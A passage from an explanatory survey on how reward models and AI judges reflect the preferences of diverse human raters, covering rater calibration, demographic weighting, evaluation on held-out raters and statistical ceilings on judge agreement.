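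Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with other models, including jury learning, on five datasets. On the largest, in which over 17,000 people rated toxic comments, DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic characteristic. It also did well on offensiveness and on doctor-patient conversations. On chatbot safety, where demographics were only weakly related to the ratings, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. Jury learning often came second but did much worse on the toxic comments.

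These results don't show how much the demographics contributed, because DEM-MoE also learns about each rater individually. On four of the datasets, 85–92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data. For the toxic comments, only 40% did, so DEM-MoE's success there is better evidence that demographics helped.

For groups with few raters, Xu and colleagues had a language model write labels in the role of a person with the missing demographics. These labels matched human ones moderately well, and the best way to mix them with real labels varied between datasets. Synthetic labels fill gaps that weighting can't, but they reflect how the language model portrays a group. If that portrayal is a stereotype, adding more synthetic labels will reinforce it.

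### Calibrating each rater's scores

Raters also use scales differently. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) adjusts for this without retraining the reward model. PEBS assumes that rater j's score for a response is

s = αⱼ r + βⱼ + noise

where r is the reward model's score, βⱼ is how generous the rater is, and αⱼ is how strongly their scores respond to a change in r. Fitting both numbers separately for each rater gives unreliable estimates when someone has supplied only a few ratings. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the population average, a technique called shrinkage:

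αⱼ(shrunk) = ωⱼ αⱼ(own) + (1 − ωⱼ) α(population), where ωⱼ = τ² / (τ² + Vⱼ)

τ² is how much α really varies between raters, and Vⱼ is the error variance of rater j's own estimate. The same formula applies to β, with its own τ² and V. For example, suppose that raters' true generosity has a variance of 100 and that the noise in one rating has a variance of 500. With five ratings, V is 500/5 = 100 and ω is 0.5, so if a rater's scores suggest that they are 20 points harsher than average, PEBS adjusts for only ten. With 45 ratings, ω is 0.9 and the adjustment is 18 points.

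Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM raters, using ratings left out of the calibration. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 23.33 points, 8.58% lower than the 25.52 points from using one calibration for everyone. Calibrating each rater separately without shrinkage already reduced the error by 7.02%. Raj also reports a 9.66% reduction on PluriHarms.

PEBS improves score predictions but doesn't help the reward model choose between responses. As long as αⱼ is positive, PEBS leaves each rater's predicted ranking unchanged, and pair accuracy on PRISM was 68.34% with or without shrinkage. Adjusting only for generosity reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the PRISM gain comes from generosity, which cancels out when the same person compares two responses. Adaptive reward features, which the next section covers, can change the ranking.

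PEBS needs at least five ratings from a person to beat the shared calibration, and with about three it does worse. It made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that it pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which could erase real differences if those people mostly come from underrepresented groups. In a separate test on HelpSteer2's coherence scores, the method greatly increased the error with two of four base models. Raj presented PEBS at a workshop on pluralistic alignment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and workshop papers usually receive lighter review than main-conference papers.

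### Weighting examples by their value for a target

A method published in October 2026 avoids sorting people into groups. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with a large, mixed training set and a small target set of trusted labels. They give every training example a weight of 1 and train a reward model on the weighted loss. They then calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have changed the trained model's loss on the target set, and update the weights:

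wᵢ ← max(0, wᵢ − η × ∂L(target)/∂wᵢ)

η controls the size of the step. Examples that improve performance on the target set gain weight, and harmful ones lose it. Repeating the process is expensive, so Driss and colleagues update the weights several times during a single training run.

Researchers trained a reward model on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a site where people vote on models' responses, and used science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the target. Weighting reduced the loss on unseen target comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave both responses a probability of 50% would score 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about this field. Weighting also reduced the loss when the target was a set of specialised prompts that Arena had selected.

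Developers could instead train directly on the trusted labels. The researchers found that using 250 trusted comparisons to set the weights and training on the rest worked best at every budget they tested. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model still helped when they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also fitted a simple formula to predict an example's weight from its text, and it worked on new examples.

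A developer could use this method to adjust for taste by making the target set a representative sample of users' labels. Examples that reflect users' preferences should then gain weight, even if nobody knows which raters share those preferences. But Driss and colleagues targeted subject areas, not populations, so their results don't show how well this would work. Weighting examples has the same limits as weighting people, and a small or biased target set would skew the weights toward the tastes of the people who labeled it.

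### Do demographics capture taste?

Demographic groups' ratings can differ on average, and in Ali and colleagues' experiments, models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. But assuming that a group's average describes each of its members is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested in 2023 whether a rater's demographic group helps predict that rater's labels. They took the model with an output layer for each of 5,002 raters and added a layer for each group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to groups at random. Real groups did no better than random ones. For women, F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. But demographics had less room to improve the predictions because the model had already learned from about 22 of each rater's own labels.

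The 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues removed that advantage by also testing on new raters. Across the five tasks, the data included 147,297 ratings from 2,614 American raters. For raters in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions, though much less than adding an ID number. For new raters, the improvement over text alone was negligible. The researchers found that demographics mainly helped with known raters whose combination of traits was unique, which suggests that the model had used the combination as a substitute for an ID number.

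Other results are more favourable to demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while ID numbers made them worse than text alone. DEM-MoE's results on toxic comments also favour demographics. Their usefulness therefore seems to depend on the method and task, but they have explained little where researchers have measured their effect. Raj found that only gender was reliably related to any of the PEBS estimates, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in generosity. Raters' traits explained a similarly small share in PluriHarms.

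*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between groups of raters in a study of social advice. The 550 raters chose between two actions in 2,262 scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. In scenarios where one action showed empathy and the other detachment, raters from the United States, England and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%.

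This is weaker evidence of shared tastes than it looks. The figures are averages over many scenarios, so two groups could disagree about every scenario and still have the same average. Only about 7% of the ratings came from people outside the United States and England. Raters under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41–42% for older groups. This difference could be chance, because each rater gave about 40 ratings and there may have been few young raters. Taubenfeld and colleagues recommend a broader sample.

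Demographics can be useful for weighting even if they predict individual choices poorly. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of the first and 50% of the second prefer response A. Always guessing A is right 55% of the time, and knowing a person's group can't improve on that. Group membership explains only 1% of the variance in choices. But a pool drawn entirely from the first group would overstate support for A by five percentage points, and post-stratification could correct this if the pool included enough people from the second group.

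Weighting therefore needs groups whose average ratings differ, but the members of each group don't have to be alike, as they do when the goal is to predict one person's taste. Most of the evidence against using demographics concerns prediction. For weighting, Eckman and colleagues recommend using social science research to find the characteristics that affect labels, then collecting them from raters. These may be attitudes instead of demographics. For example, asking raters about their religious beliefs would probably reveal more about who wants religious comfort than asking their age or gender, but the developer would also need to know how common those beliefs are among users.

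## Whether reward models predict the preferences of new raters

A reward model is trained on the preferences of the raters in its pool but scores responses for everyone else. Researchers can directly test how well it predicts other people's preferences by collecting comparisons from raters whose labels weren't used in training and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the response they chose. Accuracy is much weaker evidence of this if the same people labelled both the training data and the test data.

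### Three tests of increasing difficulty

| Test | Who labels the test pairs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New items | The training raters | The model memorised particular prompts or responses |
| New raters | Other people recruited in the same way | The pool's mix of tastes was partly luck |
| New population | People from another country, platform or user base | The recruitment favoured certain tastes |

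A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on whose labels it is tested against. Suppose that 60% of a population consistently prefers secular comfort after a loss, but three of the five raters whose labels train the model consistently prefer religious comfort. The model learns to score religious responses higher. On new prompts about grief, it will match 60% of the labels from the same five raters, but only 40% of the labels from new raters in that population. In another population, where 80% prefer secular comfort, it will match 20%.

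A reward model can have low accuracy on new raters even when training went well, because disagreement between raters limits what any model can achieve. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a game in which a player picks one of two responses and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers it. In the evenly mixed population from the earlier sections, 55% of choices favour the secular response, so a player who knows nothing about the user, like an ordinary reward model, wins 55% of the time by always picking it. Players who first learn the user's group can win 85% of the time, because 90% of group 1 choose the secular response and 80% of group 2 choose the religious one.

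### Splitting the data by rater

Developers commonly test a reward model on a random tenth of the labels. When each rater has labeled many items, almost every rater in that tenth also appears in the other nine tenths, so the test measures at best how well the model predicts the same raters' preferences on new items.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs may not show that it can predict new preferences. Many pairs can come from a single ranking, as they did for InstructGPT. If a developer split those pairs at random, most pairs from each ranking would end up in the training data, and the rest would follow from them. For example, a rater who ranked A above B and B above C must also have ranked A above C, so a model trained on the first two pairs could get the third right just by remembering where each response stood.

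When raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, a reward model may also learn to use the prompts as clues to each rater's preferences. If the test set includes labels from the same raters, this raises the measured accuracy, but it may not help the model predict the preferences of new raters.

Researchers had noticed a similar problem before reward models became common. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models were more accurate when the input identified the worker who had written each example, and they could identify the most productive workers from the text alone. They often did worse on examples from workers missing from the training data. The paper recommended using different workers for training and testing. Its results may overstate the problem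 for preference data, because writing a question reveals more about a person than choosing between two responses.

Splitting by rater means assigning each person, with all their labels, to either the training set or the test set. If several people labelled the same pair, the developer also has to keep track of the pairs:

| | Other raters' labels on the pair are in training | The pair is new |
|---|---|---|
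| Known rater | Fills a gap in a known person's record | New-item test |
| New rater | Partly tests memory of the pair | New-rater test |

The fairest comparison is between the two cells on the right, using models trained on equal amounts of data. The difference between these cells estimates how much less accurate a model is for new raters.

The number of raters in the test set matters more than the number of labels. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across raters, its average over eight new raters has a standard error of about 3.5 points, no matter how many pairs each rater labels.

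Splitting by rater is especially important for personalised models. Rater IDs helped a great deal with known raters in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments, but a model has not learned an ID for a new rater. Barreto and colleagues point out that the original evaluation of variational preference learning (VPL), a method for adapting reward models to individuals, used the same four simulated raters for training and testing. On nearly the same test, VPL scored 61.49% and Barreto and colleagues' own method scored 61.61%, but these scores don't measure how well either method would work for new raters.

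### InstructGPT's held-out raters

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the choices of new human raters. They divided their raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data, trained a reward model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until every group had been held out once. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the held-out groups.

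An appendix to the paper gives the two figures in the reverse order. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the main text describes the result for held-out raters as a small decrease.

The accuracy of 69.6% is also high given how often raters disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a new rater's choice nearly as well as another rater's choice would have. If that agreement rate holds for the test pairs, even a model that always picked the choice most raters prefer would be right only 73% to 84% of the time. The accuracy would be 73% if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair had a majority of the same size.

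The drop of 2.8 points is good evidence that the models hadn't just learned the quirks of a few individuals, but weak evidence about how well they predict the preferences of people recruited differently. Everyone in the five groups had passed the same screening, which favoured people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. They followed the same instructions and asked about difficult cases in the same chat room. Suppose that 90% of people who pass the screening dislike a certain style of answer, while only half of users do. A model that always scores this style lower would correctly predict the preferences of about 90% of raters in each of the five tests, but only half of users. The appendix claims only that the models generalise to raters drawn from the same set.

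The unscreened raters whom OpenAI hired separately provide some further evidence, since they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. But they were comparing finished language models that differed greatly in quality. In a direct comparison, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and people with quite different tastes could agree about a difference that large. The result doesn't show how often the reward model would have predicted the unscreened raters' choices between two good answers. These raters also came from the same vendors as the screened ones, so they weren't a new population in any strong sense. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need more study.

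### Why more raters help more than more labels

How many raters does a developer need before results from the pool say something about people outside it? Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between a model's average loss on its dataset and its expected loss across the population from which the raters came. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is no larger than

ε = [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + B) ) ] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ)

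- m is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each.
- W is the within-rater variance, meaning how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person.
- B is the between-rater variance, meaning how much the average loss varies from person to person.
- δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. A smaller δ makes g, and therefore the bound, larger.

One person's labels aren't independent of each other, so the proof treats each rater's average loss as a single observation with variance W/n + B. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities with a limited range, then bounds the chance that the average over m raters differs from the population's average by more than ε. Solving for ε gives the formula.

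As in the earlier formula for estimating a pool's tastes, more labels from the same people reduce only one part, here W/n, while more people reduce the effect of both parts.

Suppose that δ is 0.05, W is 0.04 and B is 0.01, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. Then g is 3.69. For 40 raters with 1,000 labels each, W/n + B is 0.01004, and the bound is

(3.69 + √(13.6 + 26.7)) / 120 ≈ 0.084

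| Raters | Labels from each | Total labels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.090 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.084 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 0.017 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 0.005 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 0.003 |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels from the same forty people barely changes the bound, which would not fall below about 0.084 even with unlimited labels. Spreading the 40,000 labels over 4,000 people instead makes the bound about 15 times smaller.

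These figures apply to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. A trained model is chosen because it fits the data best, so its training loss is likely to understate its true loss. A second bound in the paper accounts for this by counting how many meaningfully different models the training could have produced. With a million candidates and the same variances, the trained model's loss could exceed the best candidate's by up to 0.64 with 40 raters and 0.025 with 4,000. A real reward model has vastly more than a million possible settings, so the bound is too loose to predict its actual loss. It is still useful for showing how the number of raters and the number of labels affect the error.

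B also measures differences in loss, so it can miss differences in taste. If half of a population always prefers the first of two responses and the other half always prefers the second, a model that gives each response a probability of 50% has the same loss for everyone. B is then zero, even though the two halves have opposite tastes and the model predicts their choices no better than chance. The bound limits how far the loss in the dataset can be from the loss in the population, but the loss itself can still be high.

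The bound is lowest with one label per person. But a developer who collected only one label from each person would have to recruit and instruct tens of thousands of people, and couldn't check whether any of them answered consistently. A model that adapts to individuals also needs several labels from each person to learn their preferences. In practice, it makes sense to favour more raters over more labels from each, as far as the recruitment budget allows.

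The bound's most important assumption is that the developer draws raters at random from the population of interest, so it applies only to new raters from that population.

### Adapting to people the model hasn't met

If tastes differ a lot, even an unlimited pool leaves an ordinary reward model guessing about each individual. Barreto and colleagues propose a reward-feature model, which calculates person h's score for a response as

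r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_d φ_d(x, y)

The φs are features of the response that the model learns from the whole pool, and each w is how much person h values that feature. Suppose the two features are brevity and warmth, and response A scores 1 on brevity and 0 on warmth, while response B scores 0 on brevity and 1 on warmth. Someone who gives brevity a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1 will prefer A by one point, and someone with the reverse weights will prefer B by the same margin. Unlike PEBS, which rescales each rater's scores, this model can therefore rank the same responses differently for different people.

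Training requires a record of which labels came from the same rater. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights to a few of that user's choices. This is logistic regression, which needs little data.

To test the method, the researchers simulated raters. They measured 13 properties of each response, such as its length and its share of adverbs, and had each simulated rater either like or dislike each property. The rater always chose the response with more of what they liked. In the standard setup, 60 simulated raters labelled the training pairs, and each had a 70% chance of liking any property. The researchers tested the model on 500 new simulated raters.

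| Choices from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |
| Ordinary reward model, no adaptation | 62.6% |

Adapting the model to a new user clearly improved on the ordinary model when it had ten of that user's choices, but made predictions worse when it had five or fewer. Going from ten to 30 choices seemed to help, although the 99% interval for 30 extends nearly eight points on either side of the estimate.

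Learning the features from raters with known identities was essential. Keeping the ordinary reward model's features and refitting only its last layer to ten of the new user's choices gave an accuracy of 62.9%, hardly better than no adaptation. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given ten of the user's choices in their prompts. Those models date from 2024, so newer ones may be better at inferring a person's taste from examples.

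The experiments on pool size partly support the theory. Accuracy on new users rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100. But the researchers lengthened the training in proportion, so each rater supplied about the same number of labels and larger pools had more labels in total. The results therefore don't show the effect of spreading a fixed number of labels across more people, which is the choice most developers face. Accuracy on the training raters tended to fall as the pool grew, because the model had more people to fit, so a developer who ran only a new-item test would have concluded that the larger pools were worse.

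Another simulation comes closer to testing a new population. The researchers kept the users' chance of liking each property at 65% and varied it among the training raters. A mismatch lowered accuracy for both kinds of model, but much more for the ordinary one. This is encouraging, but the mismatch was mild, because all the simulated people cared about the same 13 properties and only the mix of likes and dislikes changed. In a pool of 60, about 18 people disliked each property, so the model had seen both attitudes to every property that could matter to a new user. Real newcomers may care about something that nobody in the pool did, such as whether a response respects a local custom. They also sometimes contradict themselves, which the simulated users never did.

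For a more realistic test, the researchers used existing reward models as stand-ins for people, eight for one dataset and ten for another. They trained on all but one and treated the remaining one as a new user who supplied 50 choices. They kept only pairs on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

None of the paper's experiments involved a real new rater. These stand-ins reflect human labels, but each averages over many raters, which smooths out individual tastes. Barreto and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage with real individuals, though they didn't test this. The stand-ins weren't very independent of each other. Six of the eight on the first dataset came in pairs from the same three developers, so when one of these was the "new" user, the other from that developer was usually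 among the training raters.

### Raters from another population

A few studies have compared reward models with people who had nothing to do with their training. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open models against American survey answers from the Pew Research Center and against PRISM. The Pew part used 493 questions with ordered answers, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", and covered 60 demographic groups. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the percentages of people who gave each answer. The measure of similarity was

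alignment = 1 − D/(N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and D is the sum of the differences between the model's and the group's cumulative percentages, written as fractions.

The choice of model affected alignment much more than the choice of group did. Alignment with all PRISM raters together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending on the model. But the groups matched best and worst were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and people with strong political views. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference, and most models matched the group better without the instruction.

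It is doubtful that reward models favour the opinions of Southerners, because a model with no opinion can have a high alignment with a divided group. Suppose that a group's answers to a question with four options split 40/30/20/10. A model that gives every answer 25% has an alignment of 0.83 with this group, while a model that is certain of the group's most popular answer has an alignment of only 0.67. With a group that splits 85/5/5/5, the alignment of the model with no opinion falls to 0.60. If several of the seven models gave similar scores to all answers, they would therefore appear to match divided groups better than united ones. This could explain part of the ranking even if no model had learned a group's opinions.

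The people in this study were real and mostly unconnected with the models' training. But Elle measured how well the models' scores matched the spread of a group's opinions, not how well they predicted which of two chatbot responses a person would choose. These can differ because someone may hold a firm view on immigration but still prefer an answer that presents both sides.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model on 150 pairs of responses from six datasets, four of which had supplied training data for the model. Three people estimated how ten others would divide between the two responses in each pair, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the model's prediction.

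| Pairs | Number | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 16 points |
| Several acceptable answers | 106 | 0.57 | 26 points |
| From the four training datasets | 100 | 0.73 | 22 points |
| From the two other datasets | 50 | 0.38 | 27 points |

The model did worse on questions of taste and on unfamiliar data, and worst on questions of taste in unfamiliar data, where the correlation was 0.25 on 34 pairs. Correlations tend to be lower for disputed pairs because the estimates are bunched nearer to an even split. The average errors are less affected by this and show the same pattern.

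To improve the model, Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and calculated a margin from the votes. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an eight-to-two vote gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. Training subtracts the margin from the score gap before calculating the loss, which pushes the model to separate the responses further when the votes agree. The correlation for pairs with several acceptable answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63, but with 106 pairs, a gain of that size could be chance. The votes also came from one language model, and they may not vary the way people's do.

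This study is weak evidence about new raters because it relied on three raters' guesses about other people's preferences and didn't record ten people's actual choices. Those guesses may be wrong in the same ways. The drop on unfamiliar datasets also can't be attributed to the change of raters alone, because the prompts and responses changed too.

The 2026 studies of PRISM described earlier, including PEBS and *PRISM-X*, used real people's ratings, but mostly from people already in the models' data. Besides InstructGPT's test, the clearest evidence on real new raters comes from Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 study, but its models predicted ratings of single texts, not choices between responses.

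Community Alignment would allow a stricter test, because its raters live in five countries. A developer could train one reward model on labels from Brazil and another on an equal number of labels from the other four countries, then test both on labels from Brazilians who were left out of the training data. If the model trained on Brazilian labels did better, the cause could be Brazilian tastes or its training on Portuguese text. Repeating the test with English translations of the same pairs would help to separate these two explanations.

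## Whose judgments AI judges reproduce, and how to test them

A developer who trains a reward model can find out who supplied the labels. An AI judge is usually a model that another company has already trained, and the developer adds only a prompt. The judge's verdicts still reflect some people's preferences, but the developer has no list of raters to identify those people.

### Where a judge's tastes come from

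Some of an AI judge's preferences come from its pretraining text. Coyne observed about constitutional AI that this text gives a word like "harmful" its working meaning. Companies then tune most models on raters' choices, which can affect how a model judges as well as how it writes. If a company's raters liked long answers, a developer who uses its model as a judge may unintentionally reward length.

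Some AI judges learn from another model's judgments. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, five of which used distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. One team trained a three-billion-parameter judge on safety labels from GPT-4o-mini. The new judge could reproduce whatever GPT-4o-mini had learned about safety from raters, along with GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

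A rubric's influence is easier to inspect. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists on seven yes-or-no criteria for chatbot replies to people with psychosis. A reply loses marks if it validates the user's delusion, challenges it, or gives any actionable advice. The clinicians thought, for example, that a challenge might lead the user to look for evidence to support the belief. A judge that applies the rubric perfectly reproduces the clinicians' view, but a patient's family might still prefer some practical advice to none.

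The few labels that developers use to adjust a prompt matter too. Reese and colleagues tried their criteria on three sample conversations and rewrote the criteria on which raters disagreed. In one study from the healthcare review, the prompt contained only two worked examples, so whoever chose them could strongly influence the judge's threshold. Wording can also change how strict a judge is. The judge ExaminerGPT marked leniently until researchers told it to be stricter.

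### Which groups judges agree with

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, looked for groups of raters whom models fail to match. They used four open models, with one to eight billion parameters, to label online comments for hate speech, unacceptability, offensiveness and violence. For each human label, they calculated a non-conformity score, which measures how badly the label fits the model's prediction. They summarised each rater by the quartiles of their scores, and each model by the quartiles of its scores on "ghost predictions", which are labels that no human gave to the item. Then they checked which raters' profiles most resembled each model's.

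Only the offensiveness dataset had a broad enough mix of raters to compare groups. If background made no difference, about 25% of each group would be among the quarter of raters closest to the model. When the models' profiles came from the other three datasets, the share was 21–22% for the largest group, 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. This was the lowest share of ten groups. The highest was 28–29%, for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The figures were almost the same for all four models.

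Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more people from a group isn't enough to make models match its judgments, and they suggest that pretraining text contains too few sub-Saharan African views. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment tests neither. The researchers didn't train the models on these raters' labels, so the number of raters couldn't have influenced the models. Companies had also tuned all four models to follow instructions, which could have contributed to the mismatch.

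The pattern is uncertain. With 169 people, a share of 25% has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so 21–22% could be chance, especially for the lowest of ten groups. When the models' profiles came from the offensiveness data, these men had the lowest share for two models but the second highest for another. The close match between models may come from the method. Each profile is three numbers in rising order, and the comparison uses only their proportions, so very different models can have similar profiles. Because a model's profile leaves out every item where its label matched at least one person's, a rater can be far from the profile and still give the same label as the model on most items.

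*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement more directly, by comparing each model's labels with those of every individual rater. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts per dataset. Disagreement among raters about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model matched a given rater. The choice of model and prompt also mattered more than the rater's gender, race or education. The estimated chance of agreement stayed between 46% and 55% for all groups, and the favoured group varied. The models matched white raters more often on offensiveness and politeness, but non-white raters more often on one toxicity dataset.

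Disagreement among raters partly guarantees that a judge will match fewer of them, because if they split evenly between two labels, either label matches only half. The demographic results are more informative, and they are evidence against the idea that judges favour the same groups everywhere. But Brown and colleagues go too far in concluding that under-representation isn't a substantial concern. They compared white raters with everyone else and men with everyone else, so a mismatch with a specific group, such as young men from sub-Saharan Africa, would not show up in the averages. The three models also mostly favoured the same groups within a dataset, so switching between them wouldn't have solved the problem.

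A judge can also agree equally often with two groups of raters and still treat them unequally. Suppose it matches 70% of the labels from each group. If members of the first group give their group's usual answer 70% of the time, no judge could match their labels much better. But if members of the second group give their group's usual answer 90% of the time, a judge could match their labels 20 points better than this one does.

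### How to validate a judge

A developer can check a judge against people in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the items that the judge will score, and set some aside for adjusting the prompt.
2. Recruit raters from the population whose judgments matter, and have at least three of them rate each item without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Measure how well the raters agree with one another.
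4. Measure the judge's agreement with individual raters and with their consensus, using the same coefficient.
5. Once the prompt is final, repeat the comparison with new items and new raters.

Skipping the last step makes a judge look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 50 items, and each prompt would match the consensus 70% of the time in the long run. The standard error for one prompt is 6.5 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best prompt would score about 82% by luck. The exaggeration is smaller in practice, because a model makes many of the same mistakes under different prompts.

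New items solve that problem, but as with reward models, only new raters can show whether the prompt reflects the tastes of the people who helped adjust it. Reese and colleagues tested their judges on 16 new conversations, but they had used the three earlier ones both to refine the rubric and to train their raters. Their results therefore show how well a judge matches raters who had learned the same interpretation of the criteria.

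*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 AI judges with human raters. The judges scored how well 1,994 answers matched a reference answer, and three people scored each answer too. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. The study first kept the 36 judges whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the raters' average. A judge that marks everything too harshly can still have a perfect correlation, so the study also calculated each judge's average kappa with the individual raters and compared it with the kappas between people. Twenty-seven judges were within one standard deviation of the human average or above that range. Five had a kappa higher than 0.801, led by Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813.

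These five judges may not be better than people, since they beat the human average by about 0.01 at most and the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of raters. The raters were also unusually similar. All were professionals based in North America with at least a bachelor's degree and native-level English, and they had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial. Checking an answer against a reference leaves little room for taste, so a judge could do well here and still agree poorly with people on which of two good answers is better.

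### The ceiling set by noise

An AI judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other, even if it only reproduces their average opinion. Such a judge's scores differ from a person's only because of that person's quirks, whereas two people's scores differ because of the quirks of both.

For numerical scores, the ICC shows how high a judge's correlation can go. Imagine a perfect judge of the pool's mean opinion, whose score always equals the average that an unlimited number of raters from the pool would give. If r is the single-rater ICC, this judge's correlation with the average of k raters is

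√( kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

which is the square root of the Spearman–Brown formula. The table uses the ICC of 0.241 that Broukhim and colleagues found for text responses. The last column shows how well one more person from the same pool would do.

| Reference | Perfect judge | One more rater |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Average of three | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Average of nine | 0.86 | 0.42 |
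| Average of 29 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The same perfect judge has a correlation of 0.49 or 0.86 depending on the reference, so a paper that reports a correlation should always state which reference it used. Dividing a judge's measured correlation by the ceiling, which is the perfect judge's correlation with the same reference, estimates the judge's correlation with the pool's mean opinion. For example, a judge with a correlation of 0.60 with the nine-rater average has an estimated correlation of 0.60/0.86, or about 0.70, with the mean opinion.

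The ceiling varies a lot between tasks. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the average of seven readers had an ICC of 0.62 for empathy and 0.12 for narrative complexity. A perfect judge would therefore correlate with the readers' average at about 0.79 on empathy but only 0.35 on narrative complexity. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, the nine raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another across 300 responses. Their average had an ICC of 0.996, so rater noise can't explain a judge's poor results there.

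Even a rough estimate of the ceiling can help to interpret a low correlation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), one judge's correlation with the average of three raters was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. If any two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.1, a perfect judge would still have a correlation of 0.50 with the average of the three. Unless the raters hardly agreed at all, the judge did badly on the last two tasks.

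We can also express a judge's accuracy as its rater equivalence, the number of raters whose average would match the rest of the pool as well as the judge does. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings matched the group mean better than those of 29 of the 36 participants, but its rater equivalence was only about two. Both can be true because averaging even two people's ratings removes much of their individual noise. With an ICC of 0.241, a judge with a rater equivalence of two correlates at 0.62 with the pool's mean opinion, compared with 0.49 for a single rater.

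Kappa has a similar ceiling. Suppose raters choose between two equally common answers, and two raters have a kappa of 0.80. If every item is equally difficult, a judge that always gives the majority's answer will have a kappa of √0.80, or about 0.89, with a single rater. If the disagreements are all on evenly split items, its kappa will be only 0.80. This is a rough guide for *Judge's Verdict*, which used three scores rather than two, but it suggests that the top judges, at 0.81, might still have room to improve.

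Reese and colleagues' results also need this adjustment. Their two raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, and their best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.75 with the raters' consensus. A consensus is less noisy than one rater's judgments, so a judge as good as the raters should have scored above 0.80, which makes the real gap larger than 0.05.

### What counts as a match

The same medical AI judge can look good or poor depending on the reference it is compared with. In Li and colleagues' healthcare review, median simple agreement with experts was 0.83 across the 13 studies that reported it. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

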